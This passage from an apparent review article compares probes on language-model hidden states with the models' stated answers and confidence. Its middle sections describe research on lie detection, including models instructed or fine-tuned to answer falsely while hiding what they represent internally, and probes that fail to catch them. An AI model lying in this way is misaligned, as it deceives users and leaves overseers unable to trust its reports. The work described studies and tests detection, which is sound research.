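| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

Before scaling, the neural-network probe has the lowest ECE, but answer frequency is almost as good. After scaling, all three output signals have a lower ECE than either probe. Entropy improves most, probably because unscaled entropy isn't a measure of confidence. It is high when the samples disagree, which is when the answer is least likely to be right, and Platt scaling can reverse it with a negative coefficient.

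The Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, changes less. The linear probe still has the best score after scaling, but its lead shrinks from 0.024 to 0.013 over answer frequency and from 0.037 to 0.014 over stated confidence. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so none of these signals is very informative. Yang and colleagues also found that their probe won less often once the queries were recalibrated. Recalibrating the query with a few labels removes much of the probe's advantage in calibration but leaves some of its advantage in information.

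However, a low ECE after scaling can hide errors within individual datasets. Shi and colleagues fitted one correction to several datasets at once. For the output signals of three other models, this lowered the ECE over all the data to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within each dataset stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence on two equally large sets of questions and gets 80% of one and 40% of the other right. It looks perfectly calibrated on the two sets combined, but someone who asks it only one kind of question will find its confidence off by 20 points. Accuracy does vary this widely between real tasks. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 77% of the questions about unsafe agent plans, but only 8% of the factual questions that people could look up online.

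Good calibration also didn't make the probes reliable for choosing between the model's answer and the human raters' answer. On two datasets, the recalibrated neural-network probe always gave the model's answer a lower confidence than the raters had in theirs, so the rule of taking the more confident answer selected the raters' answer on every question.

### Do the models "lie"?

Liu and colleagues traced the comparison with deception to three earlier papers, by Kadavath and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Zou and colleagues. Zou and colleagues' paper is on "representation engineering", which reads and changes directions in hidden states. The reasoning is that if hidden states encode truth more reliably than outputs do, the model must "know" that some statements are false but still give them a high probability.

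Burns and colleagues imagined future agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by misleading each other. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect from their messages, while still representing internally that they are lying. Probing their hidden states could then be more useful than asking them questions.

Liu and colleagues rejected this reading for GPT2-XL and GPT-J. If the models were hiding the truth, the disagreements should cluster where both methods are confident and only the probe is right, but mostly they didn't. They attribute the disagreements to different ways of arriving at a prediction, and use the word "deception", in quotation marks, only to match earlier papers. They add that a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Deception between people also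 involves an idea of what the other person believes, and Liu and colleagues argue that these models have no such idea.

Later researchers have made the question easier to test by defining a lie through the model's own answers in other circumstances. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. It counts a reply as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, *The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). In one part of the benchmark, a prompt tells the model to deceive the user about whether a statement is true. A wrong reply then counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers correctly (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

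By this definition, a model that consistently answers "yes" to the question about Sting is mistaken, not lying. Liu and colleagues asked their questions without any pressure to answer falsely, so their "deception" cases wouldn't normally count as lies either. The definition separates two situations in which a probe might disagree with an answer, although one could object that it assumes what is in dispute by taking the model's belief from its outputs rather than its hidden states.

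### Detecting false answers that a model has reason to give

Probes have a clear opportunity to help when a model is instructed to answer falsely, since the model gives the right answer in other circumstances. The results so far are mixed, partly because probes have threshold errors too. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on statements that Llama-3.3-70B produced under honest and deceptive instructions. They tested it on the model's honest and lying replies about whether it knew the answer to a hazardous question. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's cut-off, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a mistake in how an earlier study had set its cut-off. The study had reported catching at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies, but correcting the mistake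 reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

The AUROC of 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the lies denied knowledge, while most honest replies in the set did not, so checking only for a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any hidden states.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They also built a new direction by adding the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then subtracting the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.779 for the earlier probe. Because even a random direction can partly separate a small set, they also tested 1,000 random directions, and 97.5% scored below 0.733.

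In this test, nothing in the reply could reveal the lie, so the hidden states do add information that the reply's text lacks. But the lies and honest denials answer different questions, and the directions may partly detect that difference. The new direction also beat the random ones on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and barely on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

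A probe trained on instructed lies may also learn to detect the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from models told to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers in this test followed a character prompt, and all the true ones followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

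The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, while two others hardly changed. In another test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as the truthful one. The exception was a probe that had ranked answers backwards on the original character test.

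von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 on the shared character prompts. The information was therefore available in the hidden states, but most of the earlier probes had learned to read something else along with it. Whether playing a flat-earther is lying at all is another matter. Von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can harm users whatever its cause. Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold the contrary belief at the moment it answers, and they warn that role-play may change the belief itself.

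Cooney and colleagues also tested models trained to answer falsely. In seven families of such models from earlier research, they found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to give that reply. So they trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they reply. One treats the user as a woman when translating into French, choosing "allée" over "allé", and its written reasoning refers to her gender. When asked the user's gender directly, it again reasons that the user is female, but replies that it has no information about it.

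The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. They tried two probes and a classifier that uses only the probabilities of the model's yes/no answers to follow-up questions. On instructed lies, these three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the older probe and the output-based classifier fell to about 0.5. The new probe, which reads the hidden state after the question "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

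## What the probe gains from its training labels

A probe learns its task from labelled examples, while the query it is compared with usually gets none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their probe's better accuracy and calibration less surprising. The imbalance is still common in newer work. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 1,080 of 1,800 labelled examples in each of three subject areas and compared them with the confidence that the same models stated without such training. After the models had answered, the probes' AUROC was 0.07 to 0.15 higher. The hidden states may have contained information that the models didn't state, but the probes also had the labels to learn from.

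### What labels teach apart from truth

Some of what a probe learns from labels, such as the answer format, has little to do with truth. Querying a model on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, works only if the model treats the prompt as a request for a verdict and expresses it with the words "true" and "false". A probe doesn't need the model to do this, because training on labels links the hidden states to the answers directly.

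The training labels also give the probe the **base rate**, which is the share of answers that are correct. If 70% of the training answers are correct, a probe can give every answer a score of 70% without using the hidden state. On test data with the same base rate, it would be 70% accurate and have an ECE of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, so the base rate can explain a lead in accuracy or calibration but not in ranking.

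A probe can also rank answers better by recognising their topic. Suppose a model answers 80% of geography questions and 40% of chemistry questions correctly, and a test has equally many of each. A probe that recognises only the subject, and scores every geography answer above every chemistry answer, reaches an AUROC of 0.71 without assessing whether any individual answer is correct.

Finally, a probe can pick up surface cues in the wording. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later found that it failed on negated ones, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024).

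These explanations don't fit all of Liu and colleagues' results equally well. On SciQ, the probe scores a correct and a wrong answer to the same science question. Both answers have the same base rate and topic, so knowing these doesn't help the probe choose between them. GPT-J's 4.5-point gap must have another source, which could be the format, a difference in wording between correct and wrong answers, or real information about which answer is right.

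### Giving the query labels too

Training the query as well makes the comparison fairer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, continuing to train the model itself on questions paired with their correct answers, and compared its answers with those of the probe on the original model. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ, but the fine-tuned model's answers were 6.9 points more accurate on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK.

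Combined with the accuracies in their main comparison, these differences imply the following results for the fine-tuned query:

| Dataset | Original query | Probe on original model | Fine-tuned query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 67.5 |

On CREAK, labels raised the query's accuracy from near chance to above the probe's. On BoolQ, labels didn't help the query, but the probe was barely more accurate than the original query there.

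This weakens the claim that a model's internal states "know more" than its outputs, though how much depends on what the claim means. The check doesn't refute the reading that a trained classifier can find information the model's ordinary answers don't express, since the probe did beat the original query without changing the model. But the results on SciQ and CREAK are evidence against the reading that this information can't reach the outputs.

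However, the check isn't a perfectly matched comparison, because fine-tuning changes both the hidden states and how the model turns them into answers, and it may teach the model new facts. A probe on the fine-tuned model might also beat the fine-tuned query. The closest match would freeze the model and train only the direction that separates "true" from "false" in the output. But training that direction amounts to training a linear probe on the final state, so for last-layer probes the benefit of probing is hard to separate from the benefit of training.

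Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, ran a larger comparison on LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and chat versions of all three. They collected about 20,000 of the models' answers, labelled correct or incorrect. One method used these answers to train a small neural-network probe on the frozen last layer. Another used them to train the model to choose between "i" for "no" and "ii" for "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. This second method used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

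The frozen probe and the trained query were both tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the multiple-choice version, the frozen probe beat untrained queries. When the models had to write their own answers, the trained query clearly beat the probe. Even a query trained on multiple-choice questions did better on written answers than a probe trained on them. About 1,000 labels gave most of the benefit of 20,000.

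### Random labels

Fine-tuning tests whether the query can match the probe, but not what the probe has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe reads a property from the hidden states or learns the task by itself. Its example was a probe that identifies parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model.

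The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
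|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but more than 20 points better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the hidden states encode grammar, though the linear probe also memorised a lot. The same concern applies to the neural-network probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Kapoor and colleagues.

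Truth probes need a different kind of control, one that preserves a shortcut the probe could use on the test. If researchers shuffle the labels of unrelated questions and test on new ones, even a powerful classifier will score close to chance, because nothing it memorised comes up again. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a state's position, since some positions had higher success rates than others. The researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so each position kept its success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone couldn't explain what the real probes had learned.

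*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control. The best classifier for such a task only memorises each word's tag, so the control may not measure how well a probe learns realistic patterns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends partly on the hidden states, not just on the probe's capacity to memorise.

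A comparison with random labels also can't rule out that the probe relies on topic or wording. Both correlate with the real labels, and shuffling removes those correlations along with the link to truth. A probe that only recognises geography questions could therefore have high selectivity.

### Classifiers that read only the text

A more direct test for the influence of topic and wording is to train another classifier on the same labels but give it only the text. Kapoor and colleagues did this with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. On the written-answer version of MMLU, classifiers trained on SBERT or OpenAI embeddings did about as well as the probe for both LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral. In this setting, almost none of the probe's advantage requires access to the model's own hidden states.

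They also replaced the models' answers in the training data with other, incorrect answers, but kept the original labels. The labels still showed which questions a model tended to get wrong, but no longer matched the answers. A query trained on this data did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than a query trained on the real answers. The question alone is therefore enough to match the probe's score, but the query trained on the real answers must have learned something about how answers fit questions.

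A model also had no clear advantage in judging its own answers. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct, even though it had no access to LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states.

These results don't show that the probe used only superficial cues. The embedding models also learned from large amounts of text, so their vectors may reflect some factual knowledge. And Kapoor and colleagues' probe read only the last layer, which is often not the best one.

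In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a simpler text-only control. They asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions, had it judge its own answers, and then let it answer again. Their linear probe read the hidden state just after the first answer. The control used 202 features: 100 based on word frequencies in the question, 100 based on those in the answer, and the lengths of both.

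| What the classifier predicts | Surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will call its answer correct | 0.564 | 0.986 |
| Whether it will change its answer | 0.564 | 0.921 |
| Whether its second answer will be correct | 0.585 | 0.614 |

The probe's AUROC is far higher in the first two rows, but these concern what the model will do, not whether its answer is true. The last row is closest to the question of truth, and there the surface features come within 0.03 of the probe. Even this comparison is rough, because the probe's results in the last two rows cover only questions that the model first answered wrongly, and in the last row only the 856 where it changed its answer. Predicting success is harder on these than on all questions, where most correct first answers stay the same. The probe scored higher, at 0.774, on the corrections of another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A hundred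 word frequencies also represent the topic of a trivia question poorly, so sentence embeddings would be a stricter test.

### A few labels or none

Researchers can also reduce the imbalance without training the model, by putting solved examples in the prompt. When Azaria and Mitchell did this, the query still did little better than guessing and worse than the probe. But a probe trains on more than a few examples. Kapoor and colleagues' trained query kept improving as they added labels, with smaller gains after about 5,000.

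The opposite approach is to train the probe without labels. The label-free probe of Burns and colleagues beat the recalibrated query by 4 points, about a quarter of the labelled probe's 16.5-point lead.

This remaining quarter is the best evidence here that a probe can beat a query without learning the task from labels. But a probe trained without labels may not find truth, because the training formula favors any property that holds for exactly one of two opposite statements. Being true is one such property, and being what a particular person would say is another.

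### Training a model to state what its probe reads

If a model's outputs judge truth less accurately than its probe only because the model wasn't trained for this task, we should be able to train it to state the probe's score. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two models that reason in writing before they answer.

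They first trained a linear probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then generated 20 replies to each training question and had the probe score them. They replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end of the reply and wherever it appeared as a number in the reasoning. In one reply, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 and left the answer unchanged.

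These edits can produce contradictions, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. A second language model therefore rated how well the wording fitted the new number, and the researchers kept only the replies with the top rating. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model, which had not yet been trained for reasoning, on 10,000 of these replies. The fine-tuned model stated its confidence without needing a probe.

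The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions, which the researchers didn't use for training.

| Stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled using labels | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
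| Fine-tuned, numbers left unchanged | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Rescaling the original confidence scores with labels matched the probe's ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA, so the probe's access to labels could explain the whole calibration gap on familiar questions. But rescaling couldn't improve the ranking, and it carried over poorly to the other sets. Fine-tuning on the probe's scores improved both. Fine-tuning on the original scores hardly changed the ECE, so the improvement came from the probe's scores rather than from the additional training.

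Training closed most of the calibration gap, but some of it remained on unfamiliar questions. The probe's ECE on the other three sets averaged 0.056, half that of the fine-tuned model. Using each question's average probe score, rather than a separate score for each reply, lowered the model's ECE to 0.099. Ministral's ECE fell similarly, from 0.634 to 0.140 with separate scores and to 0.089 with averages.

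The researchers had fine-tuned a different version of the model from the one they probed. When they started from the original reasoning model instead, Qwen's ECE was nearly as low, at 0.031 on TriviaQA and 0.135 on the other sets. The model's answers were no more accurate than before, so better factual knowledge can't explain the improvement.

These results suggest that much of the gap exists because the models' original training didn't connect the stated number to the chance of being right. Xi and colleagues note that training which rewards only correct answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident correct answer. The same kind of model can learn to state its chance of being right from 10,000 examples, so the outputs can carry that information. But fine-tuning could have built a new way of computing confidence, so this doesn't prove that the original model already had a finished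 estimate that it didn't output.

A comparison of training targets gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning used information already present. For the "observed accuracy" row in the table, Xi and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with the share of sampled answers to each question that were correct. This share estimated the model's success rate more accurately than the probe's score did, yet training on it gave worse results. Their explanation is that the probe's scores depend on information in the hidden states, so the model can learn a rule that works on new questions. Observed accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden states don't encode, and the model can only memorise those differences.

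A model trained on a probe's scores also learns the probe's mistakes. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues looked at cases where the model picked the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average confidence in these answers was 0.67, and the model trained on its scores also remained confident in them.

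## Correct answers that are encoded but not produced

When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and the correct answer, Blaenavon, once. A probe that scored the replies picked Blaenavon. Training labels explain much of the usual advantage of probes, but labels on other questions can't show which Welsh town is on UNESCO's list. Unless the probe chose correctly by luck, something in the model's hidden states must have favoured Blaenavon.

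### Knowledge as the ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this **hidden knowledge** and define it in a way that researchers can measure. Take a question with a single true answer and a list of plausible candidates. Some are correct (the true answer in different wordings) and the others are wrong. A scoring method gives every candidate a number, and its score K for the question is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that it ranks the right way round:

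K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

If the question has several wordings, K is the average over them. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

External scoring methods may use only the model's token probabilities, so answer probability and P(True) are both external. Internal methods may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average K than every external one, by more than chance would explain.

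K works much like AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise K by recognising easy questions or subjects.

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B's scores for six candidates were:

| Candidate | In fact | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
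| Volvo Buses | correct | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong candidate except BMW but ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so K is 3/8. Adjusting the probability for answer length lowers K to 0.25. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong candidates and "Volvo" above two. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure.

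The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, and K measures only the order of the scores. But its highest score is 0.465, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 the probe would reject every candidate, including the two correct ones.

The example illustrates the calculation better than it proves hidden knowledge. Both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which also appears in the question, and none of the wrong answers contain it. A classifier that only looked for words shared with the question would also reach a K of 1.

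### Hidden knowledge in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. A capital city would be easier, since there are only about 200.

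For each question, they collected 1,000 random samples and the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. For the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced the reference answer, they added it. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, to label each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated the larger model's accuracy at over 99%.

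They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions about the same four subjects, using only questions where the model's greedy answer was correct. For each question, they paired that answer with a wrong one the model gave under more random sampling. If they had labelled the model's usual answers instead, most of the correct ones would have come from questions the model could answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it couldn't. The probe might then have learned to tell the questions apart rather than the answers.

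The probe had the highest K in all twelve combinations of model and subject. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of P(True), which was always the best query. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where P(True) did much better than answer probability.

However, the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used a single untrained prompt. The 40% gap therefore shows that the hidden states contain information that these particular queries don't extract. To meet Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the probe would have to beat every possible external method, and they tried only three.

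### Answers that the model almost never gives

In the most extreme cases, which made up 7.2% of questions on average, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet had a K* of 1 according to the probe. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these answers probably have even lower probabilities.

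Answer probability could hardly have ranked such answers first, because the model had generated all the wrong candidates, whereas the researchers had added the reference answer to the list. Gekhman and colleagues calculated the 40% gap using P(True), which doesn't have this disadvantage.

The probe may also have partly learned what a tidy reference answer looks like. All the correct answers in its training set matched the reference text exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. This shortcut could help in the strict cases, where the only correct candidate is a reference answer. However, the model assigned high probability to the correct training answers. If the probe had simply learned to favour probable answers, it would have ranked the added reference answers low.

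K* is also sensitive to labelling errors, because a single wrong label can change it from 0 to 1. The researchers acknowledge this, so they use K as their main measure.

### Choosing among sampled answers

If a probe can recognise correct answers, a model could generate many candidates and the probe could select one. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

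| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

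The probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing answers by their probability, without using hidden states, raised it to 22.3%, more than a third of that gain. The table doesn't include P(True), the query that scored best on K.

When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. This method requires already having the answer, so it isn't usable in practice, but it shows how much accuracy the probe loses when the model fails to generate a correct candidate. The last row shows a larger loss, since the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions on average, and the probe missed it on nearly half of these.

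Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point of accuracy from choosing answers by probe. A large gap can bring a small gain because K counts every correctly ranked pair, including those far down the list, while a choice is right only if a correct answer ranks first.

Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 samples per question. Their probe read the exact answer within each reply. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

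| Model | Trivia: greedy | Trivia: most frequent | Trivia: probe | Maths: greedy | Maths: most frequent | Maths: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The probe's gain depends heavily on the baseline. For Mistral-7b on mathematics, the probe gains 0.35 over the greedy answer but only 0.11 over the most frequent one. On trivia, the same model does slightly worse with the probe than without it. On Winobias, the pronoun test, the probe beats the greedy answer for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.14.

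The probe helped most when the model's sampled answers varied or the most common one was wrong. On trivia questions where Mistral-7b-instruct mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe picked the right answer 53% of the time, while the greedy answer was right 11% of the time. The UNESCO question is one of these. On questions that the model mostly answered correctly, however, the probe was right 89% of the time and the most frequent answer 99%, so the probe sometimes passed over a correct answer that the model gave often.

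### Recognising an answer and recalling it

In both studies, the probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question together with a candidate answer. A high score may mean only that the model can recognise the answer when someone supplies it, just as people can recognise a name they couldn't recall. The hidden state at the end of the question, from which the model starts its reply, might not encode the answer at all.

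Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined that earlier state. They gave thirteen models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each from a dataset called PopQA. They looked only at the first token of the answer and separated two tests:

- **Read** asks whether the correct token can be decoded in the layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. Its best score there has to beat the best scores of up to eight decoys, which are the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces.
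- **Write** asks whether the correct token has the highest logit at the output, leaving aside punctuation and special symbols.

A "readable failure" passes the first test and fails the second. The result of the first test depends on the decoder, so Ruscio and Thompson used three. One was the logit lens, which applies the model's output vectors to the state at an earlier layer. Another translated the earlier state into the final layer's format before applying those vectors. The third was a trained probe, which they compared with a control probe trained to pick random candidates.

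For the eight models in the main study, between 358 and 426 of the 500 questions were failures. The table shows the percentage of these failures that were readable, from the lowest model to the highest.

| Decoder | Readable failures |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Logit lens with translation | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Control probe | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three decoders agree | 9.8–16.0% |

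Some of these successes are luck, because with eight decoys a random ranking would put the correct token first one time in nine (11%), which is close to the control probe's rate. The trained probe exceeded the control by 13.8 to 20.6 percentage points, which is a better estimate of how often it found real evidence for the answer. Which failures were readable also varied by decoder. Each decoder could read fewer than half of the failures, so a lost but decodable answer isn't the usual reason these models were wrong.

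### How a readable answer loses

The correct token can have support in the middle layers and still lose at the output if another token has more. Ruscio and Thompson measure the result with the **selection margin**, which is the logit of the correct token a minus the logit of its strongest rival b. With u for the output vectors and z for the normalised final state, as before, it is

M = u(a) · z − u(b) · z

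The model selects the correct token if M is positive. To see where the margin comes from, they averaged z over all 500 questions. Calling the average z̄, they split the margin into two parts:

M = [u(a) − u(b)] · z̄ + [u(a) − u(b)] · (z − z̄)

The first part is a baseline, which shows how far the model favours one token over the other on an average question. The second is specific to the question at hand. Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of someone from Leeds but answers "London", with these invented logits:

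| | Leeds (correct) | London (wrong) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| Specific to the question | 6.5 | 4.5 | +2.0 |
| Logit | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1.0 |

The question adds two points more to Leeds's score than to London's, but London's score starts three points higher. London therefore finishes one point ahead, which makes it e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable. A decoder that compared only the question-specific parts of the scores would pick Leeds.

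In the eight main models, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures. Some tilt in this direction is expected, because the wrong token in each failure is by definition the one the model chose, and models choose tokens with a high baseline more often. Baseline logits also tend to be higher for tokens that are more common in ordinary text, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57.

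To test the role of word frequency, Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction most closely associated with it from the final state. This moved the models towards rarer words but made the correct token rank first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. Word frequency contributes to the wrong token's lead, but removing that contribution is seldom enough to put the correct token first.

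### What changing the hidden state repairs

A more direct edit strengthens the correct token. Ruscio and Thompson measured how far the final state points in the direction of the correct token's output vector, which they call the answer's support. For each failure, they set this support to its median in the model's successful answers.

In the Leeds example, suppose the output vector for "Leeds" has a length of 1.25, so a support of 10 gives a logit of 12.5. If the median support in successful answers is 12, the edit raises the logit to 15. It also changes London's logit, which starts at 13.5, because the two output vectors overlap. If London gains 0.4 for each unit of added support, its logit rises by 0.8 to 14.3, which is now below Leeds's. With a larger overlap, where London gains 0.9 per unit, its logit would rise by 1.8 to 15.3 and stay above Leeds's.

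Strengthening the correct answer made its token score highest in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures in the eight main models, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Lowering the rival's support corrected only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. In five Qwen3 models, strengthening the answer corrected from 47.0% of failures in the smallest model to 85.4% in the largest.

These repairs are weak evidence that the models had encoded the answers. The edit uses the correct answer to decide which token to strengthen, and pushing the final state far enough towards almost any token should make the model choose it. If readable answers were "nearly said", readable failures should be easier to repair than unreadable ones. But when Ruscio and Thompson paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all thirteen models, although the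 difference was statistically clear in only eight.

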